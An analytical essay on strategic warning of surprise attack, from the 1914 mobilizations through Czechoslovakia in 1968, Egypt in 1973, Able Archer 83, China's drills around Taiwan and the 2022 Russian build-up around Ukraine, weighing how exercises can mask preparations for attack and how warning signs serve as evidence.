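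The historian Turner describes a Russian plan for general mobilization that would send four armies against Austria-Hungary and base two more at Vilna and Warsaw, facing Germany. Russia's leaders first considered mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary, so as not to threaten Germany. Their generals objected that a partial mobilization would disrupt a general one if Russia needed it later. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilization on July 29, canceled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and ordered it again the next day.

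Russian mobilization did not have to lead straight to an attack. The army needed weeks to assemble and could wait behind its own border, although Russia had promised France an early offensive if war came. On July 31, 1914, Tsar Nicholas II assured the Kaiser that his troops would take no provocative action while talks continued.

German mobilization did lead straight to an attack. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, so it planned to send most of its army west, defeat France in about six weeks, and then turn east before Russia was fully ready. The route ran through Belgium past the fortified city of Liège, which controlled the railways the German armies would need. To take Liège before the Belgians could prepare, six brigades would cross the border within days of the mobilization order, without waiting for their reservists. Germany mobilized on August 1, entered Luxembourg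 the next day and invaded Belgium on August 4. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had apparently learned of the plan for Liège only on July 31.

This plan made Russia's slowness a source of danger. In the earlier example, a rival that needs 30 days gives the defender time to prepare. Germany intended to use that time to defeat France, so each day Russia gained left Germany one day less to do it. Moltke (1914), the chief of the German general staff, made this argument to the chancellor on July 29 in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*. He complained that Russia kept denying it had mobilized while preparing so thoroughly that it could advance a few days after announcing mobilization, and he wrote that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day.

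Moltke also predicted how the war would spread. Austria-Hungary had mobilized eight army corps against Serbia, and Russia was preparing to mobilize twelve. Austria-Hungary would therefore have to mobilize the rest of its army, Germany would have to support its ally, and France would have to support Russia. Each government could then say that it had only responded to another. He wanted Germany to mobilize and left out Germany's encouragement of Austria-Hungary, but the sequence he described was close to what happened.

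His suspicion of Russia had some basis. According to *The First World War*, a history of Austria-Hungary's part in the conflict, the Russian foreign minister complained to the German ambassador about Austria's eight corps without mentioning that Russia had begun to mobilize 13 corps and two fleets. But Russia would have mobilized, and had reason to hide it, whether it wanted war or feared a German attack. As evidence of Russia's aims, its mobilization therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one. German mobilization was excellent evidence that an attack was coming but poor evidence of Germany's motive, because under this plan Germany would have invaded Belgium even if it had mobilized out of fear.

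### Schelling on mutual alarm

Thomas Schelling writes in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that in these mobilizations, the steps a country took to prepare for war were the same ones it would take to start one, and that they looked that way to its enemy. The railways added to the danger because their schedules were so complicated that stopping partway would have caused chaos. A government that paused could find itself less ready than its neighbors.

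In Schelling's view, the worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it will win if it strikes first and lose if it is slow. Suppose a state would lose 30 units in a war if it struck first, 100 if its rival did, and nothing if there were peace. Striking first is better than waiting only if the rival is more than 30 percent likely to be about to strike. Two states that both put this chance at 20 percent will wait. If each then sees the other mobilize and raises its estimate to 35 percent, both have reason to attack, although both would have preferred peace. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, had already examined whether rational governments could be driven to attack in this way, as each side's fear increased the other's.

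The danger is much smaller if a state's forces can survive a first strike. If being struck first would mean a loss of 35 instead of 100, waiting is better unless the chance of an attack exceeds about 86 percent. Schelling therefore wanted forces that could safely wait, such as missiles in submarines. Such missiles are always ready, so they give an observer no warning, but their government has little reason to fire them in a hurry. A permanently ready army massed at a border also gives no warning, but it may be an attractive target.

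Forces that cannot stay ready for long are also dangerous because a government may feel pressure to use them before their readiness declines. Bombers that take off during an alarm burn fuel and tire their crews, so they return less ready than when they left. Israel cannot keep its reservists mobilized for long either, so after calling them up it must soon choose between striking and sending them home. Schelling saw some value in such instability, since governments that fear an accidental war may avoid starting small ones.

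### Did the timetables cause the war?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that railway timetables "imposed" the First World War on Europe's statesmen, as Ham recalls in *War by train timetable*. Later historians have challenged this view, as Gavin notes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, and its strict form is hard to defend. Tsar Nicholas cancelled general mobilization for a day. On August 1 the Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east, and Moltke told him it was impossible, partly because Germany had stopped updating its plan for a main attack on Russia in 1913. A general from the army's railway department later argued that most of the army could have been sent east.

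Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*, disagree about what should replace Taylor's account. Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military schedules overwhelmed a working political process, because the continental governments had given very little thought to the terms of a settlement. He also thinks diplomacy could never have been separated from the risk of war, because that risk was what pressured governments to compromise. In his account, Germany was reacting to Russian moves more than its critics allow, and Russia and France knew the risks they were taking.

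Dale Copeland answers that the order of the mobilizations is a distraction. He argues that Germany wanted to fight before Russia became too strong and so preferred a continental war to a local one, while Russia and France mobilized only because they expected war within days. Stephen Schuker largely agrees, and adds that Germany had no intelligence that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Jervis thinks Germany's fear of a stronger Russia was not unreasonable, even if Germany could have found a better policy.

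Another explanation allows the mobilization timetables a larger role. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, argues that Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk. He backed a local war against Serbia and accepted that it might become a continental one, hoping to split Russia from France and Britain. The gamble failed when Russia ordered general mobilization.

In Copeland's account, a slower German plan would only have delayed the war, but in Jarausch's, Bethmann Hollweg might have used the time to retreat. Early on July 30 he did press Vienna to accept mediation, though some historians think he mainly wanted Russia to take the blame for the war. Van Evera (1984) adds that the haste was based on a mistake, because machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage. If Germany had planned to defend its western border, it could have mobilized and waited,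 giving other governments time to find out whether the chancellor's offer was sincere.

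## Exercises that hide preparations for attack

An army that cannot hide its preparations for an attack can describe them as an exercise. Attacks and exercises both require troops to leave their barracks, reservists to report for duty, trucks to bring up fuel and ammunition, and headquarters to move into the field. Most of the soldiers can believe they are training, so even an officer who talks freely may support the cover story.

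Frequent exercises hide preparations for attack better than rare ones. Suppose that 10 weeks in every 1,000 end in an attack, so that the chance in any given week is 1 percent, and that the rival always mobilizes before attacking. If it also mobilizes for exercises in 10 percent of the 990 peaceful weeks, its neighbor will see 109 mobilizations, 10 of which precede an attack. Each mobilization then raises the neighbor's estimate of the chance of attack from 1 percent to about 9 percent. If the rival mobilizes in 60 percent of the peaceful weeks, the neighbor will see 604 mobilizations, still with only 10 attacks, and each one raises the estimate to only 1.7 percent.

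Each mobilization is now weaker evidence of an attack, so the neighbor is right to take it less seriously. But there are still 10 attacks, and to be ready for all of them the neighbor would have to go on alert 604 times instead of 109. Few countries could keep calling up their reservists more often than every other week. The neighbor needs evidence of something that happens before attacks but rarely during exercises.

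### Czechoslovakia in 1968

Alexander Dubček became leader of Czechoslovakia's Communist Party in January 1968 and began to allow freer speech and more open politics. Soviet leaders feared that the reforms would spread to other countries or weaken the Warsaw Pact. The CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, a collection of essays and declassified papers, describes Soviet military preparations through the summer.

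On May 9 the CIA reported that Soviet troops in Poland were moving toward the Czechoslovak border. It counted 39 Soviet divisions that could take part in an intervention, but thought Moscow was only threatening Dubček to make him slow his reforms.

Warsaw Pact troops began to enter Czechoslovakia on May 31 for an exercise called Šumava, which ran from June 20 to 30. It was meant for headquarters and signals units, and the Czechoslovaks expected the troops to go home when it ended, but many stayed. In mid-July the Czechoslovak defense ministry said that 35 percent had left. CIA analysts wrote that Prague now had to negotiate the departure of the rest, and that the Soviets might withdraw these units only temporarily. The last of them left on August 3, but Soviet forces waited just outside the border. Western observers noticed that the signs guiding military convoys into Czechoslovakia were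 still up.

A larger exercise had begun by then. On July 23 Moscow announced that its supply services would practice in the western Soviet Union, and a week later it extended the exercise to East Germany and Poland. It recalled reservists, took trucks from the civilian economy and mobilized units from Latvia to Ukraine. An invasion would require all of these steps, and a supply exercise gave an innocent explanation for them. The CIA warned that the exercises might be preparations to intervene, but most American analysts still expected restraint. Early in August the agency's Office of Strategic Research concluded that the Soviet command had needed only about two weeks to prepare to intervene if its political leaders chose to.

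Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders then met at the border from July 29 to August 1 and appeared to settle their quarrel. A Warsaw Pact meeting in Bratislava on August 3 ended in a mild statement, and the Soviet press stopped criticizing Prague for two weeks. Most of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, went on holiday near the Black Sea. Officials in Washington worried less, although the forces around Czechoslovakia had not stood down and an air defense exercise began on August 11.

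The Soviet leaders decided on August 18 to invade, and American listening posts found that Soviet military communications had gone silent across Central Europe. On August 20 Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, heard that the Politburo had returned to Moscow for an emergency meeting. He told President Lyndon Johnson that an invasion was probably coming, but Johnson thought the meeting was about arms talks that Washington and Moscow were due to announce the next day. On the night of August 20, 20 divisions with about 250,000 men began to cross the border.

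American analysts had missed very little of the build-up. They could not have discovered the decision to attack in July because nobody had made it yet. The summer's exercises had completed the slow preparations in advance, which cut the time between the decision and the attack to about two days. From early August, Western governments could know that the Soviet army was ready, but they could expect little notice of its orders.

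Most of what observers saw was consistent with either a threat or an invasion, since troops at the border also put pressure on a government. The trucks and reservists were somewhat better evidence of an invasion, because taking them from the economy in summer was expensive. But an expensive threat is also more convincing, so Moscow might have accepted the expense just to frighten Dubček.

The most distinctive evidence came from an American satellite, which photographed crowded airfields and Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones. Such markings are very useful when invading a country whose army drives the same vehicles, but have little use in a supply or air defense exercise. However, the satellite sent its film back in a canister that the Americans recovered only after the invasion. Washington did learn of the radio silence and the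 Politburo's early return in time. Johnson's explanation for the meeting did not account for the radio silence.

A National Security Agency history on The Black Vault, a website of declassified records, answers "yes and no" to the question of whether the invasion was an intelligence failure. It cites a scholar who thought the warning system that the Defense Intelligence Agency built later would almost certainly have produced a warning. Such a warning seems more plausible in the last three days before the invasion than in July.

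### Egypt and Israel in 1973

Egypt needed to hide its plans more than the Soviet Union did, because Israel would fight back. Israel had taken the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and the two armies faced each other across the Suez Canal. Only about 450 Israeli soldiers held the forts along the canal, with tanks behind them. Israel relied on reservists, who normally took weeks to call up and move to the front, or days in an emergency, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 years on*.

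Egypt called up reservists and sent them home again more than 20 times in 1973. *Exercises and a lack of confidence building measures*, by the defense blogger Corporal Frisk (2016), describes how Egypt massed a large force on its side of the Suez Canal that spring. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. David Elazar, the chief of staff, was less sure and ordered an alert that lasted until August. He formed new units and moved equipment closer to the fronts, which cost millions of dollars. Egypt did not attack during the alert. Anwar Sadat, its president, later wrote that he had not intended to go to war in May but had wanted Israel to think he would.

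The false alarm made Zeira's judgment look better than it was. If attacks come in one week out of a hundred, someone who always predicts peace will be right 99 percent of the time without knowing anything about the enemy. The money Elazar spent was not wasted, since the new units and the equipment near the fronts were useful in October.

Zeira's confidence came from a theory that Israelis called "the conception." The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated how the war began, summarized it as the belief that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyze its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. The part about Egypt had once been accurate, and came partly from Ashraf Marwan, a senior Egyptian official who was passing secrets to Israel.

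Late in 1972, however, Sadat chose a more limited war. His army would cross the canal and hold a strip of land within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles, so it did not need to destroy Israel's air force first. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* explains that Israelis thought of victory in purely military terms and assumed that Arab states would not start a war they could not win. Sadat expected even a small success to force Israel and the United States to negotiate.

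On October 1 Egypt began an exercise called Tahrir 41. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), many Israeli officers were worried because Egypt's Soviet backers had used an exercise as cover in 1968. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence lieutenant on the southern front, wrote two papers that week arguing that the exercise hid preparations for war, but his superior did not pass them on.

The Forward's *In the trenches, panic and disillusionment* describes what Israeli lookouts could see by October 5. Large convoys had been arriving for a week. The Egyptians were raising their sand ramparts every day so they could fire into the Israeli rear, and preparing slopes at dozens of points for launching rubber boats. Albert Mendler, who commanded the only Israeli armored division in the Sinai, thought these preparations meant war. Military intelligence attributed them to the exercise.

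On the night of October 4, Soviet aircraft began flying the families of Soviet advisers out of Egypt and Syria. Invented figures suggest how much this should have mattered. In the earlier example, exercises were so frequent that 10 of 604 apparent mobilizations were real. Suppose that an ally suddenly evacuates its families before half of all attacks, but in only one of every 200 weeks with an ordinary exercise. Evacuations would then accompany 5 real mobilizations and about 3 exercises, so when one occurs, the chance of an attack rises from 1.7 percent to about 63 percent.

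The figure would be lower if Moscow evacuated the families because it feared an Israeli attack. Israeli intelligence used the same fear to explain why Syria was massing troops, and Israeli pilots had shot down about a dozen Syrian fighters in September. But fear of Israel did not explain the boat slopes well, because they would not help Egypt stop an attack. An exercise did not explain them well either, because an army can practice crossings on a waterway behind the front. The slopes and the evacuation were therefore the most distinctive evidence, and together they were much stronger than either alone.

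Israel also had hidden listening devices in Egypt, which officials called the "special means," and only Zeira could order their use. The Wilson Quarterly reports that he refused to do so until the morning of October 6, while Elazar and the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, believed the devices were on and had picked up nothing useful. The lack of useful intercepts would have been good evidence that no attack was coming only if the devices had been on.

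Spies in the Egyptian army would have been less useful than one might expect. Nearly all Egyptian officers were still unaware of the attack two days before it, according to figures that an Israeli general gave the Agranat Commission (The Jerusalem Post, *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*).

Marwan warned Israel on the night of October 5, and Israel began to call up its reserves the next morning. Israel expected the attack at 6 p.m., but Egypt and Syria struck at 2 p.m. The commission found that this four-hour error further disrupted the deployment of Israel's regular forces, particularly at the canal.

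The commission published its first findings in April 1974. It blamed military intelligence for holding on to the conception after Egyptian policy had changed, and for explaining the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. It also criticized Zeira's promise to give the army enough warning to call up its reserves, and JTA's *Nation stunned by Agranat Committee report; many see Elazar as scapegoat* lists this criticism among the main findings. The commission called for the removal of Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's deputy, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, resigned soon afterward.

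The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* questions whether the conception caused the surprise and points out that military planners need working assumptions. The Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph puts more weight on the promise of warning. He argues in Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* that Israel's leaders were certain they would have at least 48 hours to prepare. The two explanations are compatible, because a mistaken theory about Egypt would have done less damage if Israel had kept enough troops at the canal to hold it against an attack that came without warning.

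### Rules for announcing exercises

European governments agreed to announce military exercises to make them harder to use as cover for attack preparations. They began with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a broad agreement between the two blocs and the neutral states, and strengthened the rules at Stockholm in 1986. The Vienna Document, which they adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011, also provides for yearly exchanges of military data, according to *Key documents* from the OSCE, the 57-member security organization that now oversees the rules.

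| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises that states must announce | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armored combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Normal notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops |
| Inspections on demand | None | Yes | Yes |

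The Helsinki rules covered only a strip of Soviet territory 250 kilometers deep, while the Stockholm rules extended to the Urals. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, the first such inspection.

An unannounced mobilization is much stronger evidence of a coming attack when the rival usually announces its exercises. Suppose the rival still mobilizes in 60 percent of peaceful weeks but announces nearly all of these exercises, leaving only 2 percent of peaceful weeks with an unannounced mobilization. If the rival would never announce an exercise before an attack, an unannounced mobilization raises the neighbor's estimate of the chance of attack from 1 percent to about 34 percent.

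An aggressor could announce an exercise and then attack, as the Soviet Union did in the summer of 1968. But 42 days' notice would give its neighbors time to prepare, and foreign observers might notice live ammunition or boats that the exercise did not need. The observers would probably learn less by questioning the officers, who might know as little about the plan to attack as most Egyptian officers did in 1973.

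The rules have a large exception for snap exercises, which a government orders without telling the troops in advance. The government has to inform other states only when the troops start to move. Snap exercises have a legitimate purpose, which is to test how quickly units can respond. But if governments hold many, an unannounced mobilization again becomes ordinary. According to the Security and Human Rights Monitor, Russia has used this exception and has also held exercises just below 13,000 troops to avoid having to invite observers. Western officials generally called this exploiting loopholes rather than a violation. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for a 2017 exercise, but NATO governments suspected the real number was much higher.

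The Vienna Document has since lost most of its value for judging Russia. The German Federal Foreign Office says Russia has blocked the regular updates since 2016. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine requests meeting with Russia, Vienna Document participating states* reported that, shortly before the invasion of 2022, Ukraine complained that Russia had ignored a request under the document to explain its troop movements. In 2023 Russia refused to take part in the annual data exchange, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023), although 50 states supplied their data on time. Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defense minister, had already said the document remained formally in force but had no prospect of working in practice.

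Graef (2025) proposes that the OSCE reassess the requirements for notifying and observing exercises. OSCE members decide by consensus, so Russia can block any change. The rules are still useful between states that follow them, but few of those states expect to attack one another.

### China's drills around Taiwan

China and Taiwan have no agreement of this kind. China claims the island, refuses to renounce force, and sends aircraft and ships toward it almost every day. It has also held six or seven much larger exercises there since August 2022. The latest exercise mentioned in Reuters' *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening* (2026) was Justice Mission 2025, in late December 2025.

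By mid-afternoon on December 30, Taiwan's defense ministry had counted 71 aircraft, 13 naval ships and 15 coast guard and other official vessels, plus four warships in the western Pacific, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A Taiwanese official said each round of drills had been larger than the one before. Tang (2026), in *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations*, instead finds the size and locations broadly similar to those of earlier drills, but thinks the Chinese military rehearsed more of an invasion and is trying to stay ready all year. He attributes this to an order from Xi Jinping to be capable of operations against Taiwan by 2027, which is not a decision to attack.

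Taiwan's defense minister, Wellington Koo, said in June 2026 that the warning time for a Chinese attack was getting shorter. To Vima's *China launches war games around Taiwan as tensions rise* cites analysts who think that frequent and complex drills blur the difference between training and preparing to attack. Koo gave no figure, and his government is trying to raise defense spending to 5 percent of the economy, so he has a reason to stress the danger. His claim is plausible for some kinds of attack but much less so for others.

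A Chinese exercise around Taiwan could most plausibly hide preparations for a blockade or a sudden strike. In December 2025, Chinese coast guard ships practiced intercepting and detaining vessels, which is consistent with the blockade exercises China has held since May 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Special Report, December 31, 2025* (2025). These drills put ships and aircraft where a blockade would need them, so China could start one by keeping them there and stopping merchant ships. DW (2025) reported that China did not say how long the December exercise would last. Without an end date, Taiwan can't tell that a drill is running late, as Prague could when Soviet troops overstayed their exercise in 1968.

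A landing would be harder to hide. China would have to gather hundreds of ships, load them with soldiers, vehicles and ammunition, and protect them during the crossing. The Taiwan Security Monitor notes that the December exercise included a Type 075, a large ship that carries helicopters and landing craft. Chinese state media said it was the first to join such an exercise around Taiwan. China can practice for an invasion with one or two of these ships but cannot carry one out with them, so their presence is weak evidence of an coming attack, as a dozen barges in a Channel port would have been in 1940. The drills have probably shortened Taiwan's warning of a full invasion less than its warning of a blockade, although year-round readiness would shorten both.

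How much Taiwan should discount a drill also depends on how often China holds one. Flights happen almost daily, so they are very weak evidence of a coming attack. But China held large exercises in only about one week in 25 between August 2022 and December 2025, which is rare enough for each to deserve attention.

Taiwan has begun to train for a Chinese exercise that suddenly becomes an attack. In June 2026 its forces spent five days practicing how to move quickly from peacetime to wartime status. If they can do this faster, they will need less warning and can wait for better evidence before calling up reservists. The drawback is that Beijing can also draw conclusions about Taiwan's intentions from the practice. A Chinese spokesperson said that it revealed the Taiwanese ruling party's "malicious intent to seek independence by force."

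## Lists of warning signs in 1983 and 2022

Warning services try to decide before a crisis what they would count as evidence of an attack. They list the steps a rival would have to take and watch for each one. These steps are called indicators. Cynthia Grabo, who spent much of her career on American warning staffs, used that word only for what analysts expect to see, and called an actual report of such a step an indication.

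In Grabo's method, analysts weigh indications rather than count them, because a few facts may outweigh a long list of others. They give the most weight to events that depart furthest from the rival's normal behavior. A step that is common before attacks and rare at other times has a high likelihood ratio, so analysts need to know what happens in ordinary years as well as in crises. They also need to keep old reports, because preparations often begin months before an attack and the last week or two may bring fewer new signs than the weeks before.

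Grabo thought that an extraordinary build-up of forces was often the most important warning sign, since states rarely pay for one unless they expect to use the forces. She added that a state ready to attack may hold back if its rival gives way. A warning can therefore be correct even if no attack follows, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the analysts were right.

A correct warning may also change nothing. American-led forces in Korea first met Chinese troops in late October 1950. By November 15 the American committee responsible for warning had judged a major Chinese intervention likely. The American-led forces kept advancing toward the Chinese border anyway, and China launched its main offensive on November 26.

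### What the KGB told its officers to watch for

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed conference of Soviet intelligence officers to begin a permanent watch for American preparations for war. The program was called RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) describes it as an effort to give early warning of American intentions. According to a declassified CIA article, Moscow cabled KGB offices abroad on February 17, 1983, that the task had become especially urgent, and ordered them to recruit new agents and use all their operational staff.

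The KGB catalogue *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* dates from 1984, so officers may have had a somewhat different list in 1983. The explanations in the last column of the table are not from the catalogue.

| Area | Examples of what officers were to watch for | A possible ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Many official cars at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington | A budget dispute, a state funeral |
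| Military | Bans on leave, missile submarines leaving port in a hurry | An exercise |
| Intelligence | New travel restrictions on Soviet representatives, expulsions | A spy scandal |
| Civil defense | Campaigns for blood donors, closed museums | A shortage of blood, building repairs |
| Economic | Mass slaughter of livestock, bank assets moving to Switzerland | A drought, a falling dollar |

Most of these steps would make sense for a government expecting a nuclear war, but the catalogue does not rank them and rarely mentions how often they occur in peacetime. According to the catalogue, a museum might also close on the pretext of repairs, and troops might stay at high readiness on the pretext of an exercise. An officer who took this literally would report a museum closure regardless of the stated reason. Other entries are more careful and exclude staff activity that belongs to a large NATO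 exercise.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that offices abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Suppose a list has 100 signs, and each appears in 5 percent of peaceful weeks and in half of the weeks before an attack. A peaceful week will produce about five signs and a week before an attack about 50, so five signs are strong evidence that no attack is coming. But if officers report only what they see, headquarters will receive five alarming messages and nothing about the 95 missing signs. If it then orders a closer watch, the officers will notice more ordinary events and send more messages, even though the rival has done nothing new.

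In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, based largely on Warsaw Pact archives, Miles doubts that RYaN could have driven Soviet decisions in this way in 1983. He found that it was still a KGB institute's research project on using computers to analyze intelligence. In February 1983 Erich Mielke, who ran East Germany's security service, the Stasi, complained that the list was too narrow. A month before Able Archer, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence said that the fundamental decisions about the system had not yet been made. The final list, with 292 signs, dates from 1986, the year the Stasi reviewed progress in its *Report on development and achieved state of work regarding early recognition*.

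The cables of February 1983 do not contradict Miles, because the KGB could start collecting signs before it had agreed how to weigh them. Collecting signs this way would have made alarming messages more common, but it also gave experienced officers a reason to distrust those messages. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, considered RYaN a waste of time.

### Able Archer 83

NATO ended its autumn exercises each year with Able Archer, which practiced how its governments and commanders would release nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) recounts the 1983 script, in which fighting between Soviet and American proxies in the Middle East draws in the superpowers. Soviet forces then take Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and invade West Germany on November 4. From November 7 to 11, headquarters staff exchanged the messages that would lead to nuclear strikes.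 Able Archer was an exercise for command posts and did not involve large troop movements.

Relations were already bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on September 1, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe.

The exercise also differed from those of earlier years. The National Security Archive (2013) lists several new elements in that autumn's maneuvers, including an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers on 170 flights under radio silence. A British report of March 1984, republished by the National Security Archive, adds that NATO had substantially changed its message formats. Earlier scenarios had begun with NATO forces on general alert, but this one simulated moving them to it in stages. A Soviet analyst using Grabo's method should have noticed these changes, but they were modest evidence of an attack because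 NATO had reason to make its training more realistic whether or not it planned one.

During the exercise, a Soviet air army in Central Europe went on alert. According to Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, the alert included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons." Perroots did not have American forces raise their readiness in response.

### Two American verdicts

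The first full American assessment, a Special National Intelligence Estimate of May 1984, concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. It treated their military moves as a controlled show of strength. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote it, later said the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans." President Reagan was less sure and wondered whether the Soviets might be "scared of us & think we are a threat," as quoted by the National Security Archive.

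Perroots reopened the question in January 1989, as he retired from running the Defense Intelligence Agency. He asked what might have happened if the United States had answered the Soviet alert with a precautionary alert. Two senior CIA officials conceded in reply that another officer in his place might have recommended one, with serious consequences.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the panel that had proposed the Team B experiment, then reviewed the episode and interviewed more than 75 people. In its February 1990 report, the board found that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger." It had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to judge how worried they were. It accused American analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders knew, as Americans did, that the United States would not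 start a war. Jervis had described the same mistake in governments that do not understand why their own forces look threatening. The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for 12 years to have the report released, considers it proof that the war scare was real.

Miles replies that American reports are evidence of what Americans believed, not of what Soviet leaders believed. He traces most accounts of a near-war to Gordievsky, who remembered a telegram of November 8 or 9 about an alert at American bases. No copy of it has been found. The files of Soviet allies suggest that their officials knew roughly how the exercise would go. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored the circuits NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and believed they would recognize a real order.

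Miles's best evidence is the timing of the alert. He writes that it ended on November 9, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. Commanders could have relaxed then if they only wanted to show vigilance, but hardly if they feared that the exercise was hiding a nuclear attack. The Politburo, which would have had to take part in any decision to strike first, did not meet until November 15 and then discussed domestic matters, although it had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down.

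Some Soviet evidence supports the opposite view. In February 1984 an article in a Soviet military journal said that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to distinguish from preparations for large-scale aggression. The journal was confidential, so the article was probably not propaganda aimed at foreigners. But an officer can find an exercise hard to distinguish from an attack without believing that an attack is coming. In a later study, the CIA acknowledged that it did not know how far the scare reflected real fear and how far parts of the Soviet state had used it for their own ends. Most KGB files remain closed.

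On this evidence, some Soviet units took serious precautions, but the leadership probably did not expect war. The situation could still have become more dangerous if Perroots had recommended an alert, because Soviet intelligence would then have had a real change in American readiness to report, rather than indirect signs such as full parking lots.

### The Russian build-up around Ukraine

In the spring of 2021 Russia massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, described the move as a readiness check, and sent many of them home. The equipment they left behind shortened the preparations for a later attack, and the episode made the next build-up look like a repetition. When the troops returned that autumn, their number alone was weak evidence that Russia would invade. In December Moscow demanded that NATO stop expanding and pull its forces back from Eastern Europe, which gave it a reason to look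 ready for war even if it did not plan to invade.

Other signs were harder to explain as pressure.

| Sign in early 2022 | Its use in an invasion | Would a state that was only threatening do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Well over 100,000 troops near the border | To fight on several fronts | Yes, Russia had done it the year before |
| Units from the Russian Far East in Belarus, for an exercise that Belarus extended on its last day | To take the shortest route to Kyiv | Quite possibly, since this threatens the capital |
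| A military bridge over the Pripyat River, close to the border | To move vehicles south | Possibly, since armies practice bridging |
| Blood supplies near the front | To treat the wounded | Less likely, because blood keeps for only a few weeks |
| National guard units trained to control crowds | To hold captured towns | Unlikely |
| Large white letters painted on vehicles | To tell them from similar Ukrainian ones | Unlikely |

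The KGB's list also included blood, but stocks of blood beside an assembled army are much stronger evidence of a coming attack than a campaign for donors in an American city. Reuters reported the stocks in late January 2022, citing American officials, but a Ukrainian deputy defense minister denied the report. The painted letters served the same purpose as the white crosses of 1968, but observers noticed them only in the last days before the invasion.

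The American government was already alarmed in November 2021, when President Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow to warn against an attack. A month later American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive for early 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops. The British government largely agreed. In January 2022 it accused Russia of looking for a pro-Russian politician to install in Kyiv, and in February it published a map of the routes an invasion might take.

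Even so, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said on February 11 that the United States was not claiming that Vladimir Putin had made a final decision. A week later Biden said he was convinced that Putin had. By then Washington estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine, including national guard units and the forces it backed in the east.

The build-up continued during that week, but it cannot fully explain why Biden went from doubt to conviction. When asked how he knew, he cited American intelligence capabilities. The press soon reported that the United States had learned that Russian commanders had been ordered to proceed. American officials later said that intercepted messages and human sources had been revealing parts of the plan since the autumn.

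Secret sources were therefore probably decisive in Washington, though nobody outside government can measure how much they added. A correct forecast was possible without them. In January, Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, two analysts of the Russian military, used public evidence to argue that a major war was likely. They considered the deployments together with Moscow's demands, which NATO was almost certain to reject. But analysts could hardly tell from public evidence whether Putin had given the order to invade.

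Secrecy can help distinguish a threat from a plan to attack. A government that only wants to frighten its neighbor benefits when the neighbor sees its tanks, hospitals and stocks of blood, so it may pay for all of them. But it gains nothing from secretly giving orders to commanders or choosing a new government for the neighbor, unless it expects these plans to leak.

### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv disagreed

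Western governments could see much the same deployments, and commercial satellite companies were selling many of the pictures. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but he believed it had not decided to. He was in Kyiv when the invasion began on February 24 and had to leave by road. Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March that the Americans had been right. French intelligence had thought that Russia would lose far too much by conquering Ukraine and that it had other options.

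Many Ukrainian officials and analysts also thought the Russian force was too small to occupy the country against determined resistance. Russia had fewer than 200,000 troops for an invasion, while Ukraine had about 200,000 people in its armed forces and a population of around 40 million. But Ukrainian leaders' public statements did not fully reflect what they believed. President Volodymyr Zelensky later said that an open warning would have caused panic and cost the economy $7 billion a month.

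Some allies also distrusted American intelligence because of its false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. They had less reason to distrust reports of deployments they could check themselves, but they still had to take reports of secret Russian plans partly on trust.

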